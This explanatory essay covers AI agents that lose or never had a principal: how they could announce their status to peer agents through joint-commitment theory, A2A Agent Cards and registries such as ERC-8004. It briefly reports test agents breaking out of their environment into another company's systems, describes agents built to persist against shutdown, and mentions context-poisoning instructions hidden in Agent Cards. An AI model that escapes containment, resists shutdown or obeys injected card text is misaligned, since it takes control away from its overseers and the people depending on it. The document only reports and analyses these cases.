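# How a newly independent AI agent announces its status to other agents, and how far they can expect it to do what they ask

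## What a newly independent agent is

An AI agent is software that pursues goals by choosing and taking actions. Most agents today consist of a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a payment account. An agent normally works for a principal, the person or organisation that directs it and is responsible for what it does. A newly independent agent has recently stopped acting for a principal, or started without one.

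Two agents are peers when neither has authority over the other. A peer can only make a request, which is a message that tries to get the other agent to act but cannot compel it. Acceptance is the other agent's statement that it will do what was asked, and delivery is doing it. Compliance means both acceptance and delivery.

Such dealings usually depend on the agents' principals. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for agent commerce on blockchains, lists as one limit of present-day agents that they cannot prove their existence or reputation without a human sponsor. If an agent with a sponsor fails to deliver, the other party can at least contact the sponsor.

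Suppose a small logistics company sets up a routing agent, R, to assign shipping orders to carriers. A second agent, P, works for a retailer. Each morning P sends R its orders, R replies with a carrier and collection time for each, and P plans the warehouse's day around the answers. Then the logistics company dissolves, and nobody switches R off. R's computing account still holds months of prepaid credit, its logins still work, and P's orders keep arriving. R now has no one to report to, and P hasn't been told that there is no longer anyone to complain to about R.

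### Four cases of independence

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a principal pays for the agent's wallet and computing, gives it an objective and answers for the results. An agent can lose some of this support and keep the rest, so "independent" covers several different situations.

An agent may start without a principal, though people were still closely involved in the nearest real examples. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) cites tee_hee_he, an agent whose social-media and wallet credentials existed only inside a sealed region of a processor, so that no developer could act as the agent during its run. The design also had a timed-release recovery window, which suggests that the developers gave up control only temporarily. Spore.fun, a blockchain experiment that began in 2024, had a rule that only AI agents may create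 AI agents, but people wrote the rule and the code that implemented it.

R's case is different because R had a principal, which is now gone. Hu and Fangting name three ways this happens. The owner may die, or lose the cryptographic key that gives access to the agent. The owner may also be a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a body whose members govern it through votes on a blockchain, and the members may drift away. These cases differ for a peer such as P. If the owner only lost the key, P could still find them, ask what R was for, and perhaps hold them liable, although they could no longer give R instructions. A dead owner leaves an estate, whose executors may not realise that it includes running software. An abandoned DAO leaves no particular person for P to contact. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) explores a deliberate version, in which people set up agents to outlive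 them. It is speculative design, a genre that invents artefacts from a possible future to argue about them.

An agent may also pass to a new principal through a sale, merger or inheritance. It still has a principal, but the new one may want something different from it. If a rival of P's retailer bought R, P would have more cause for concern than if nobody owned R. Hu and Fangting's fictional technical standard, ERC-42424, would require every agent's owner to name an heir, so that orphaned agents would pass to a new owner.

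Lastly, an agent may be financially independent, meaning that it pays its own running costs. Such an agent can still have a principal. In the arrangement that Hu and Fangting take as typical for agents on blockchains, the agent pays for its computing out of its earnings, while the owner holds the keys, sets the objective and collects the surplus. Earning an income affects how long the agent can run after the owner has gone. R has prepaid credit but no earnings, so it can run only for months, whereas an agent that kept covering its costs would not run out of money.

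### Self-sovereign and feralized agents

The recent term "self-sovereign agent" covers part of this idea. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a lasting AI system that obtains and allocates the resources for its own operation, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without continuing human involvement in running it. The formal definition has four properties. Operational independence means the system performs tasks without real-time human oversight. Resource autonomy means it acquires, manages and spends enough money or computing credit to run without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means it can continue across different computing infrastructures, which makes it hard for any one actor to shut down. Adaptive capability means it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools to keep performing as its surroundings change.

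Qu and colleagues divide self-sovereignty into four levels, each of which adds properties to those of the level below.

| Level | What defines it | What the agent still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with tools, under outside supervision | A sponsor's accounts, computing and payments |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds and spends its own funds, and breaks even | A particular host or identity-checked account |
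| 3. Replication-persistent | Does not depend on any single running instance | Strategies and tools that may stop working as conditions change |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revises its own strategies, tools and code | No single administrator |

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some chosen period, such as a week, is at least as much as it spends on model calls, outside tools, hosting, transaction fees and failed attempts.

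R meets almost none of this. It is a level 1 agent whose sponsor has vanished, and it runs on what the sponsor left behind. It is newly independent but not self-sovereign. An agent could also be self-sovereign without being independent, for example if it paid its own running costs for years under an owner who read its logs every day.

Hu and Fangting's term fits R better. They call an agent "feralized" when it has become principal-less, keeping the abilities it acquired under an owner's care but no longer bound by the owner's constraint. In biology, the word describes domesticated animals that establish populations outside human control. Feral animals develop in new directions under new pressures rather than turning back into their wild ancestors, and Hu and Fangting expect the same of agents. As operators replace the underlying models, memory accumulates and markets reward some behaviours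 over others, the agent's behaviour gradually departs from the objective its owner wrote.

The two accounts differ here. Qu and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents that keep the high-level objectives their developers gave them and adapt only the means. They say they chose this restriction to make the risks tractable, so fixed objectives are an assumption, not a finding. If R's objectives do stay fixed, P can still use R's old job description as a fair guide to what R will do, but the description becomes less reliable the more they drift.

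### Why peers go on as before

Hu and Fangting's central observation is that R's peers cannot see its change of position: "Nothing on the chain marks the transition." The change would matter less if they could. A blockchain network treats a payment as valid if it is signed with the right key, and does not check who holds that key. Keys do not expire when their owners die, so a dead owner's wallet leaves the same record as a sleeping owner's.

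*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a survey of cryptocurrency investment agents, lists among its limitations that public blockchain data alone make it difficult to tell whether an agent trades autonomously or with a human in the loop. The researchers had months of daily wallet balances, so a peer with only a few exchanged messages to go on will hardly do better.

An agent's owner watches for errors and corrects them, and peers never see this work. When the owner disappears, the work stops. Hu and Fangting argue that drift then goes undetected without monitoring and accumulates without correction, but that the agent behaves as usual at first. P can therefore learn very little from its good experience in the weeks after the company's dissolution. R would have sent the same sensible carrier assignments whether or not the company still existed, and P would have gone on trusting R as it had trusted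 a company with an address.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* is speculative design, but this part of it follows from how keys work and does not depend on the fiction. It applies less fully outside blockchains, because an agent on an ordinary hosted account stops when the credit runs out or the login lapses. The sign that it has no owner is then that it stops responding, and by that time P has spent months relying on an agent that nobody was looking after.

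The claim about drift has weaker support. Hu and Fangting base it partly on Adam and Eve, two Spore.fun agents that Hu and Rong (2025) followed on social media for *Spore in the Wild*. The two started from identical code. After about two weeks of different interactions, a developer proposed letting the community help design their offspring. Adam posted a rejection of human involvement, while Eve posted in favour of it. Hu and Rong caution that these posts were language-model outputs conditioned on different memories, with no intent behind them. In another episode, internet users repeated an insult so often that it entered an agent's stored memory and the agent began to repeat it. Both episodes show that contact with others can quickly change an agent's behaviour. But developers were present throughout, and neither episode shows how far an unattended agent would drift in a year.

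### Capability, disobedience and legal personhood

Losing a principal does not make an agent more capable. R assigns carriers exactly as well the day after the dissolution as the day before. Independence is not disobedience either, because R has stopped receiving instructions and has not defied any.

The reverse combination occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human's approval. Hyperdimensional's later essay *On the Loose* calls those agents rogue but not sovereign, because they ran on OpenAI's computers throughout and staff could have cut the power. It also argues that some self-sovereign agents may turn out to be lawful and productive, and that an agent can become self-sovereign without consciousness or personhood. Learning that R has no principal therefore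 gives P evidence that nobody will step in if something goes wrong, but is not by itself evidence that R is hostile.

Qu and colleagues note that legal systems do not recognise AI software as an independent legal actor, and that courts look instead to developers, deployers or operators. They discuss a limited legal personality under which people could sue or fine an agent and require it to carry insurance, but they warn that developers might use this status to shield themselves from liability. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* says that law cannot work without, among other things, a way to identify the responsible actor and some assurance that funds are available, and an orphaned agent may offer neither. R is therefore independent in fact but has no standing in law, and P's retailer could not enforce R's promise as a contract against R.

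### What exists now

Spore.fun is the best-documented attempt to create agents that live on their own income. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a provider of secure computing, launched it on 25 December 2024. According to Hu and Rong, each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on the social network X, and paid for its computing from the proceeds. An agent whose token reached a valuation of $500,000 could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. Under the rules, an agent that missed this target had to delete itself. The experiment ran for five generations, with two new agents in the second, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By May 2025 only the original agent survived, with $114,072 in its wallet.

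That balance came from people speculating on a token, not from work the agent had sold. Qu and colleagues say that most agents of this type depend on a single source of income, usually such tokens, which leaves them exposed to changes in platform policy.

The agents' independence is also in doubt. Hu and Rong (2026) state in *Sovereign Agents* that not even the deployer, acting alone, can control or terminate a Spore.fun agent. But their case study from the year before reports that the developers could end any agent at will with a "kill switch", and that they rewrote the launch procedure when automated traders kept buying up the new agents' tokens. X could also suspend the agents' accounts. The case study, which describes the agents' sovereignty as provisional, deserves more weight on this point because it drew on interviews with the developers.

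Newer evidence supports this. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents with persistent memory, a means of payment and a budget that running costs use up. One agent in the project publishes a blog under the name sami. An early post describes a $600 starting budget, 85% of which went on staying in operation. After 75 days, sami reported having spent $2,370 and earned $50 (*The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost*, 2026). In *The Agent in the Paper Is Not Me*, sami reported still being active on day 117, in July 2026. Nobody has audited these figures, but if they are right, the agent had earned about 2% of its costs and other people's money had kept it going.

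Claims of independence are often exaggerated elsewhere too. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* started with more than 1,900 AI-labelled cryptocurrency projects and found that most of the agents did not execute trades autonomously. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) judged 0.9% of the entries in a public blockchain register of agents to be genuine. Almost all the rest were either empty or mass-produced and inactive.

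Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet but call one a near-term possibility. Hyperdimensional calls such agents inevitable. Hu and Fangting describe agents that keep trading for decades after their owners die. All three are predictions, but R's situation doesn't depend on them coming true. It requires only a working agent, some unspent credit and an operator who has gone away. Nobody seems to know how many agents are in that position, and they would be hard to count where nothing marks the transition.

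This raises the questions of what R can credibly tell P about its new position and what P can expect when it asks R for something.

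## When an agent owes its peers notice that its status has changed

P still relies on R's answers, unaware that the logistics company has gone. If R stops answering, or starts choosing carriers for its own purposes, P will find out when a lorry fails to arrive. A short message beforehand would let P line up another router. Around 1990, researchers studying groups of cooperating programs developed a theory of joint commitment that explains when one agent owes another such a message.

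### Why good intentions are not enough

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) begins with an example in which driver A is leading driver B home until B recognises the way. Suppose each intends to do its part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises it doesn't know where B lives, it has to give up the plan, but the arrangement doesn't stop it from speeding off without signalling to B.

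The arrangement can fail even if neither driver gives up. If A makes an unexpected turn, B may wrongly conclude that A is lost and make other plans. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may assume that B now knows the way and drive on. Because either driver could have dropped out silently, each has to guess what the other's actions mean.

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) reports similar failures among software pilots flying simulated helicopters for military training. In one case, the commander broke off an engagement and flew back to base, leaving its company at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. R could fail in either way, by abandoning P's orders without giving notice or by running out of prepaid credit before it had given any.

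### The joint persistent goal

Levesque and colleagues build the duty to communicate into the definition of a joint commitment. They start with a single agent, which has a persistent goal p if it believes that p is not yet true, wants p to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true or never will be. The goal may also depend on a reason, q, and the agent can drop the goal if it comes to believe that q no longer holds. "Believes" and "wants" are technical terms here for states that a program can have.

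Extending this definition to two agents by replacing belief with mutual belief would make it contradict itself whenever one agent learned something before the other. Mutual belief means that both agents believe something, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. The agents would have to keep the shared goal until they mutually believed it was finished, but an agent that privately found the goal to be impossible would drop it at once.

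Levesque and colleagues therefore require less of each member. A member has a *weak goal* if it wants p to become true, or if it believes that p is already true or impossible and wants to make that mutually believed. Two agents have a *joint persistent goal* when three conditions hold:

1. They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that they both want p to become true.
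3. Until they mutually believe that p is true, that p is impossible or that q no longer holds, they mutually believe that each has p as a weak goal.

Let p be "every order P sent for Tuesday has a carrier and a collection time". Suppose R finds that it is locked out of the carriers' booking system. R's duty to tell P follows in four steps.

1. R now believes that p is impossible, so it stops wanting p, and the joint persistent goal ends.
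2. P hasn't heard about the lockout, so R and P do not mutually believe that p is impossible. R must therefore still have a weak goal.
3. R no longer wants p and doesn't believe that p is true. It can have a weak goal only by wanting to make the impossibility mutually believed.
4. R keeps that new goal until it succeeds, which normally means sending P a message.

The same argument applies if R privately learns that p has been achieved. In either case R's commitment to the work turns into a commitment to report on it.

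Losing a principal is a different kind of event. After the dissolution, P's orders are still unfinished and still possible, but R may have lost its reason for handling them, if that reason was that the company wanted it done. The 1990 definition of a weak goal has no clause for a member who privately learns that the reason has gone. Read strictly, it would keep R working until P knew too. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, closed this gap with a clause that covers R. As Jennings (1993) restates it in *Commitments and conventions*, a member who privately finds the goal irrelevant may stop pursuing it but must make its irrelevance mutually believed.

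Silence is also more harmful under this theory, since P must keep pursuing the joint goal even if it merely suspects that R has dropped it. Levesque and colleagues argue that this is rational because the partner is committed to speaking up if the work becomes futile, and because joint projects would collapse if everyone quit at the first doubt. P's persistence is therefore sensible only if R does report.

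Levesque and colleagues assume, unrealistically, that the agents can always reach mutual belief. Jennings points out that they can't when messages may get lost or arrive at uncertain times. In practice R would have to settle for an acknowledgement from P, and resend its message if none came.

### Whom to tell

R may have dozens of peers, and the theory covers only those that share a goal with R. Jennings's more flexible scheme separates commitments from conventions, which Cohen and Levesque's definition combines. A commitment is a pledge to do something, and a convention is a rule for when to reconsider a commitment and what to do then, including whom to inform.

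Under his sample convention for agents with limited bandwidth, an agent reconsiders a commitment when it has fulfilled it, cannot fulfil it, or no longer has the motivation for it. An agent that has fulfilled a commitment informs every agent whose commitments are related to it. If it drops the commitment for either of the other reasons, it must inform the agents that depend on it strongly, meaning those that cannot succeed without the work. It informs those that depend on it weakly only if it has communication capacity to spare. P depends strongly on R if R is its only source of carrier assignments. A retailer's agent that merely compares R's choices with those of another router depends on R weakly.

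Jennings's minimum convention for joint commitments requires a member to tell the others if its commitment to the objective changes, or if its commitment to pursuing that objective with this particular team changes. The second requirement covers a member that leaves the team but continues towards the same objective alone. For example, R could keep assigning carriers but stop taking P's warehouse schedule into account. R would owe P notice even though its output might look normal for weeks.

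### When a message is worth sending

Joint intention theory doesn't lay down a precise policy for communicating, as *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) observes. Tambe's system for running teams of agents, STEAM, supplies one by comparing costs. Let τ be the probability that the other members don't already know that a joint goal has ended, C<sub>mt</sub> the cost to the team if they act in ignorance of it, and C<sub>c</sub> the cost of the message. If B is the benefit of ending the goal in good order, sending the message is worth B − C<sub>c</sub> and silence is worth B − τC<sub>mt</sub> on average. The agent should therefore send the message if and only if

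τ × C<sub>mt</sub> > C<sub>c</sub>

Suppose R has decided to stop work on Friday. A message costs $1, a lost day at the warehouse costs $4,000, and there is a 95% chance that P doesn't know. The expected cost of silence is 0.95 × $4,000 = $3,800, so R should send the message. R should send it even if it is 99% sure that P has already heard, since the expected cost of silence would still be $40. Silence is cheaper if the other agent would lose only 50 cents by not knowing, because that is less than the cost of the message.

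Often R won't have decided to stop. It has lost its principal, and this may or may not end the arrangement with P. For such cases Tambe adds δ, the probability that the event really does end the joint goal, and C<sub>n</sub>, the nuisance caused by a false alarm. The agent should then announce an end only if

δ × τ × C<sub>mt</sub> > C<sub>c</sub> + (1 − δ) × C<sub>n</sub>

Suppose the dissolution has a 10% chance of stopping R's service, and P would waste $600 by switching routers needlessly. The left side is $380 and the right side is $541, so R should not announce that the service is over unless it puts the chance above about 14%. But STEAM has another type of message, a warning that the joint goal is under threat. A warning has no nuisance cost, though it brings somewhat less benefit than a definite notice. Even if the benefit were $200 less, a warning would be better than silence. An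 announcement that R has lost its principal is usually a warning of this kind.

Tambe tested the rule on simulated helicopter teams. Teams of four that followed it completed their mission under all six sets of conditions he tried. So did teams that always communicated, but they sent 10 to 20 times as many messages, and with more than six helicopters their simulation could not run in real time. Teams that rarely communicated got stuck on the way to the battle position under normal conditions. In a separate transport mission, a near-silent team did well with one or two messages but failed when Tambe made the transports arrive late. An agent can manage with few messages while everything goes to plan, but losing its principal is a departure from the plan.

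These teams were built to cooperate, and the rule counts costs to the whole team. R has no obligation to cooperate once it is on its own. If it earned fees from P, it might lose them by announcing that nobody backed it any more, so a rule that counted only R's costs could favour silence. STEAM also used rough values (low, medium and high), so the dollar figures above are more exact than the values Tambe's agents used.

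### Which of R's commitments survive

Some of the promises P relies on were made by the logistics company, not by R. The company's contract with the retailer set prices and compensation for missed collections, and R only carried out the work. R cannot take over the contract because it has no legal standing, and it should not let P believe that compensation is still available.

R made its bookings with carriers in the company's name, on the understanding that the company would pay. R can still send the carriers addresses and times, but its permission to spend the company's money came from the company, and nobody is left to renew it. The carriers therefore need notice as much as P does.

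The orders that R has already accepted are R's own commitments, and whether they still bind R depends on why it accepted them. If R accepted them because the company wanted the retailer served, that reason ended when the company dissolved, and R may drop the orders once it has told P. If the two agents understood that R would handle the orders for as long as P wanted, R is still committed. R and P have probably never settled which it was, so R should tell P what it is going to do.

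### Agents that never made a commitment

All of this depends on an earlier joint commitment. Jennings allows an agent to attach any convention to its individual commitments, including an empty one under which it tells nobody anything. An agent that started without a principal and has made no agreements has no duty of notice under the theory, although it may want to introduce itself to find work.

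R and P may not have a joint commitment either. Levesque and colleagues contrast the convoy with ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate by following the rules of the road but aren't a team. P's daily dealings with R might be closer to traffic. In STEAM, a joint goal forms when one agent requests it and all the others confirm. By that test, R and P form a new joint goal each morning when R confirms the orders, and it ends when both know that the carriers are in place. If the company dissolves overnight, between batches, R owes P no notice, even though the lack of warning would harm P as much as it would during a batch.

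P could have closed this gap at the start by making its first request conditional on R's reporting any change in who ran R. Jennings notes that an agent that needs something from another should also ask it to adopt a convention for reporting on that thing.

The theory is also weak because it defines commitments by what agents believe and want, which P cannot inspect. Levesque and colleagues accept that their account offers no way to detect deception, and add that there is no joint commitment if either party is suspicious of the other's goals. Other researchers treat commitments as public records of what one agent owes another, so no one needs to inspect an agent's beliefs or wants.

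### What the announcement should contain

The theory implies most of what a useful status announcement would include. P has to be able to connect the message to the agent it has been dealing with, or it won't know which arrangements are affected. It needs to know who R's principal is, or that R has none, because R's reason for working may have depended on having one. It also needs to know what R can no longer authorise and which commitments R is keeping. P needs to know R's current goals because R might pursue the old objective in a new way, and it needs a list of the requests R will consider so that it can decide whether to keep sending orders.

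The announcement should also have an expiry date. Levesque and colleagues mention in a footnote that the reason attached to a joint goal can include a date after which the commitment lapses. Both agents know the date in advance, so the commitment can end without another message. An expiry date would have helped the helicopter company whose scout crashed, and it would help P if R's credit ran out.

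*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for AI systems in general. Each ID combines an identifier for one running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, with attributes that describe it. The table compares the two, with invented entries for R.

| Item | What R might state | Nearest match in the ID |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and continuity | Same software, memory and signing key as the company's routing agent | Identifier, which a saved and reloaded instance keeps |
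| Principal | None since 3 March | Name of the deployer |
| Lapsed authority | Cannot spend company money or offer compensation | None |
| Commitments | Will complete orders accepted by 5 March; has dropped all others | None |
| Current goals | Assign the cheapest reliable carrier | System prompt, in part |
| Requests it will consider | Carrier assignments, up to 200 orders a day | System card, in part |
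| Expiry date | Void after 31 March unless renewed | None |

A system card describes a system's abilities, limits and test results. Chan and colleagues suggest that an ID should link to one, along with a database of past incidents and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. P would want the incident record too, so R's announcement should link to it if it exists. Some rows have no match because the ID helps a stranger decide whether to deal with a system, whereas a status announcement tells existing partners what has changed.

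The larger difference is who issues the document. Chan and colleagues design their ID for deployers, the organisations that run AI systems for users, and leave open how it would work for systems without one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which builds on the proposal, adds that an ID could be stolen. R has a simpler problem, because its old ID could be authentic in every respect and still name a company that no longer exists. Chan and colleagues distinguish verifying an ID from checking that its contents are accurate, and their example of outdated contents comes from a working company. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card. If P reported a fault to the deployer named in R's ID, nobody would read the report. Nobody at the company will correct the ID either, so R has to do it, in a place where P will look.

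## How agents publish who they are and what they offer

The most likely place is R's Agent Card, the file in which an agent describes itself under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. A2A is an open standard for sending work to another agent without seeing that agent's tools, memory or plans. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), a guide for developers, Google published the protocol in April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Version 1.0 froze on 12 March 2026, and on 17 August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, also under the Linux Foundation.

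Ghumare reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counted 65 organisations that publish a card, and a client that follows the specification could read the cards of only ten. Suppose R and P both use A2A and R's card is readable.

### What an Agent Card contains

The table lists the main fields in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, with a card that the logistics company might have written for R.

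| Field | Required | What it contains | R's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | A readable name | Carrier Router |
| Description | Yes | The agent's purpose, in plain text | Assigns shipping orders to carriers |
| Provider | No | An organisation's name and web address | The logistics company |
| Version | Yes | The agent's version number | 1.2.0 |
| Interfaces | Yes | Addresses for requests, in order of preference | One address on the company's domain |
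| Capabilities | Yes | Optional protocol features, including extensions | Push notifications |
| Input and output formats | Yes | Types of data the agent takes and returns | Structured text (JSON) |
| Skills | Yes | Tasks the agent can perform, with keywords and sample requests | Choose a carrier and collection time for each order |
| Security requirements | No | How a client must identify itself | API key |
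| Signatures | No | Cryptographic signatures over the card | One, by the company |

P needs the interfaces field most because it gives the address for orders. Each entry in the field also names a message format and an A2A version, and a client uses the first entry it supports.

The capabilities field, which Ghumare calls "a promise, not a wish list", is binding only for features of the protocol, not for the work itself. If R's card did not list push notifications, R would have to answer any request for them with an error.

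A signature lets P check that nobody has altered the card since it was signed. Any edit invalidates the signature, so R can publish a corrected card with a valid signature only if it holds a signing key that P accepts.

An agent may also keep an extended card, which it shows only to clients that have identified themselves. R could use one to tell its existing customers that nobody is looking after it, without telling every stranger. But the extended card has the same fields as the public one, so it has the same gaps.

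### What the card cannot express

Everything on R's card is still true after the dissolution except the provider entry. R has the same name, address and skill as before. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the same data types, confirms that the provider field is optional.

R has no good way to correct it. A provider entry must include an organisation's name and web address, so there is no standard value for "none". R could leave the dissolved company in place, which would mislead P, or delete the entry. A missing entry gives P little information, because agents with owners leave it out too. One of the sample agents in Ghumare's guide has no provider entry. Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, a trimmed version of the A2A card, has no field for one.

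The specification describes the entries in the skills field as behaviours that the agent is "likely to succeed at", which is an estimate of ability. R could truthfully keep its skill entry even if it had decided to turn down every new order. A2A lets an agent reject a task when it arrives, or later if the agent finds that it can't or won't proceed, so P can't assume that R will accept a request that matches a listed skill.

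R can't withdraw its services by emptying the list of skills either, because a required list must have at least one entry. The specification is slightly inconsistent here, since its example of signing a card uses a card with no skills.

The next table compares the card with the seven items that R's status announcement should contain.

| What P needs to know | Where R's card could state it |
|---|---|
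| Identity and continuity | Name, interfaces and signatures, in part |
| Principal | Provider, which can name one but cannot record its loss |
| Lapsed authority | No field |
| Commitments | No field |
| Current goals | No field |
| Requests it will consider | Skills, in part |
| Expiry date | No field |

R's best option within the core fields is to rewrite the description, which could say "Assigns shipping orders to carriers. No operator since 3 March. Cannot offer compensation." If P is a language model that reads descriptions, it may detect the change, but a conventional program would probably use only the address and the data formats.

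Even a language model has reason to be careful with this text, because a card's description or sample requests can contain instructions meant to manipulate the agent that reads them. The second part of Ghumare's guide describes this attack, which the security company Palo Alto Networks calls context poisoning. Ghumare advises developers to treat cards as untrusted input. If P's developers did this by keeping free text away from the model, P would never see R's notice.

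### Adding a status field

A2A extensions can add information that the core card lacks. Each extension entry has an identifier, a description, a set of parameters and a flag that makes support for it compulsory. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an extension that the communications company Twilio built for an agent's response time, which has no field in the core card.

A2A's example extensions include ones for timestamps, tracing and routing. None of those is for reporting a change of principal, and version 1.0 has no core field for that either.

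OpenA2A (2026), which is separate from the A2A project, comes closer. It proposes an agent identity that fits into the A2A card, with procedures for replacing the identity's keys and for suspending or revoking it. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing that anyone can submit to the internet standards body. If R's identity were revoked, P would learn to stop relying on it, but would not learn that R had lost its principal.

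R could write its own extension with all seven items. A2A's *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance* lets anyone develop and publish one, but P would have to understand it. *Extension Manifest Convention*, an experimental proposal, points out that A2A sets no format for an extension's contents, so a client that finds an unfamiliar one can only ignore it. The extension would also be missing from Google Cloud's trimmed card, which leaves out the capabilities field where extensions are listed.

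R could get P's attention by marking the extension as required. Under the A2A specification, R would then have to return an error to any client that did not declare support for it. P's next batch of orders would fail, and P's developers would have to find out why. This would cause the interruption that the notice was supposed to prevent, so it makes sense only if dealing with R under the old assumptions would be worse for P than losing a morning's assignments.

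### Where P finds the card

A2A clients can find an agent's card at a fixed web address, through a catalogue or in their own settings. The fixed address is the path `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the agent's domain. The path is the same for every agent, so a client that knows the domain can work out the full address. Ghumare warns developers not to put the card behind a login, because new clients would be unable to discover it.

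R's card and interface are both on a domain that belonged to the logistics company. If nobody renews the domain's registration before it expires, both will go offline. Someone else could then register the name and publish a different card at the address where P expects R's. R should therefore move to an address it can keep, and list the new address in the old card while it still controls that card.

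Agent Community (2025) describes an alternative that puts a short pointer to the agent in the domain name system, with an optional field to make migrations safer. This would make R's move easier to announce, but R would still need control of the old domain to change the pointer.

A registry could help peers find R after it moves. A2A has no standard registry, as Ghumare notes, and leaves the choice of catalogue to the client. The available registry designs differ in whether an agent without an owner could register.

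### Agent Name Service

The Linux Foundation announced the Agent Name Service (ANS) in June 2026. Its overview, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes an open specification that connects an agent's domain name with certificates and transparency records. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a name. A transparency log is a public record designed so that nobody can remove or rewrite an entry unnoticed. The published specifications are still drafts.

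An agent needs a domain to have this kind of identity. Domain registrars normally ask for a named registrant with contact details, and R has no legal standing. R could keep using the company's domain until it expired, or ask a person or company to hold one for it. An agent that started without a principal would face the same obstacle, so in practice ANS is easier to use for agents backed by a person or company, even one that only holds the domain.

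The overview illustrates an Agent Name Service (ANS) identity with three checks: the identity belongs to a domain, the registration is current, and the other party holds the right key. R would pass all three on the day after the dissolution. It would presumably fail the second if someone withdrew the registration, but the people who would have done so no longer work for the company. ANS leaves applications to decide what a peer may do, so P could not take R's valid registration as a sign that anybody is responsible for R.

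### ERC-8004

ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the blockchain Ethereum, is more open. It consists of three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token. The token points to a registration file with the agent's name, its description and links such as the address of its A2A card.
- The reputation registry stores ratings from the agent's clients.
- The validation registry records requests for independent checks of an agent's work, together with the results.

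To register, a caller runs a function on the blockchain and receives the token. The proposal describes no check on who the caller is, and whoever holds the token counts as the agent's owner. An agent with its own key could therefore register itself and appear as its own owner. Because registration is easy, most entries may be worthless, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found in the register it examined.

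If the company registered R before it dissolved, the token is in the company's wallet. R can change where the token points only if it can use that wallet's key or the company made it an authorised operator. Otherwise, R may still be able to edit the registration file if the file is at an ordinary web address that R controls. If the file is on IPFS, a storage network where a file's address depends on its contents, any edit produces a new address while the token still points to the old file. R would then have to register again under a new number, without its old ratings.

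An owner who does hold the key can also attach extra information to the token under any label. R could add the label "principal" with the value "none". The registry would then emit an event, a public notice that any program watching the blockchain can pick up. P would have to be watching and know what the label meant.

The blockchain keeps old pointers permanently, so P could look up when R's entry had changed. P could also see any transfer of the token to a new owner. But the company's dissolution involves no blockchain transaction, so R's entry would still show the company's wallet as its owner until someone with the key transferred the token.

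### National standards in China

China issued national standards for agent interconnection in 2026. How a national scheme affects R depends on whether it requires an agent's identity to be tied to a person or company that is responsible for it. If it does, R could not register by itself, and its existing entry should end when the company is dissolved. That would serve P better than a registry that anyone may join, as long as someone told the registry about the dissolution. Without such a rule, P would be in the same position as under ERC-8004.

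### How a change reaches P

Cards and registries are mostly pull systems, in which P learns something only when it checks. In a push system, R would send the news to P. A2A's feature called push notifications only covers tasks that P has already requested. P can give R an address for updates about a particular task, and R can post a task, a message, a change in the task's status or an output there. There is no notification for a change to the card.

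R could instead include the notice in its reply to P's next batch of orders. A2A distinguishes messages, the conversation around a task, from artifacts, the task's outputs. The A2A specification warns clients not to rely on messages for critical information, because a client that disconnects and reconnects may miss some. R should therefore put the notice in the artifact that contains the carrier assignments, which P has to read anyway. A program that extracts only the carrier and collection time could still miss it.

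R could also act as a client and send P a message without waiting for an order. This works only if P has an interface that accepts requests, and a retailer's agent that only sends orders may not have one.

If R relies on its card alone, P may go on using an old copy. The specification encourages clients to store cards, because cards rarely change and fetching them each time wastes bandwidth. The server can state how long a copy stays fresh. Suppose that R's server allows seven days:

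1. P fetches the card early on 2 March and stores it.
2. The company dissolves on 3 March, and R publishes a corrected card that evening.
3. P's copy is still fresh, so P doesn't look again. It sends orders on the mornings of 4 to 8 March in the belief that the company stands behind R and will pay compensation for a missed collection.
4. On 9 March the copy expires, and P asks the server whether the card has changed.

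P may not get the new card even then. To avoid downloading an unchanged file, P sends the server a short tag that identifies its stored copy. The specification lets the server derive this tag from either the card's version number or a hash, a code calculated from the card's contents. Suppose the server uses the version number, and R rewrote the description but left the version at 1.2.0. The tags will match, so the server will reply that nothing has changed, and P will keep the old card for another week.

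R can avoid this by giving the corrected card a new version number. It can also shorten the period for which copies stay fresh, although this doesn't affect copies that peers already have. A more reliable remedy would be for P to request a fresh card each morning before it sends its orders. This would add one small request a day, which is trivial compared with losing a day at the warehouse.

A daily check would not help if P's developers had copied the card's contents into P's settings, which A2A also permits. P would then never fetch the card, and would learn of the change only if R put the notice in a reply or contacted P directly.

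## How peers check an announcement

Suppose P has fetched R's corrected card, which gives a new address for orders and includes the words "No operator since 3 March" in its description. R may have written this, but so may somebody who wants to receive P's orders, since a notice of a new address is an easy way to divert an agent's customers.

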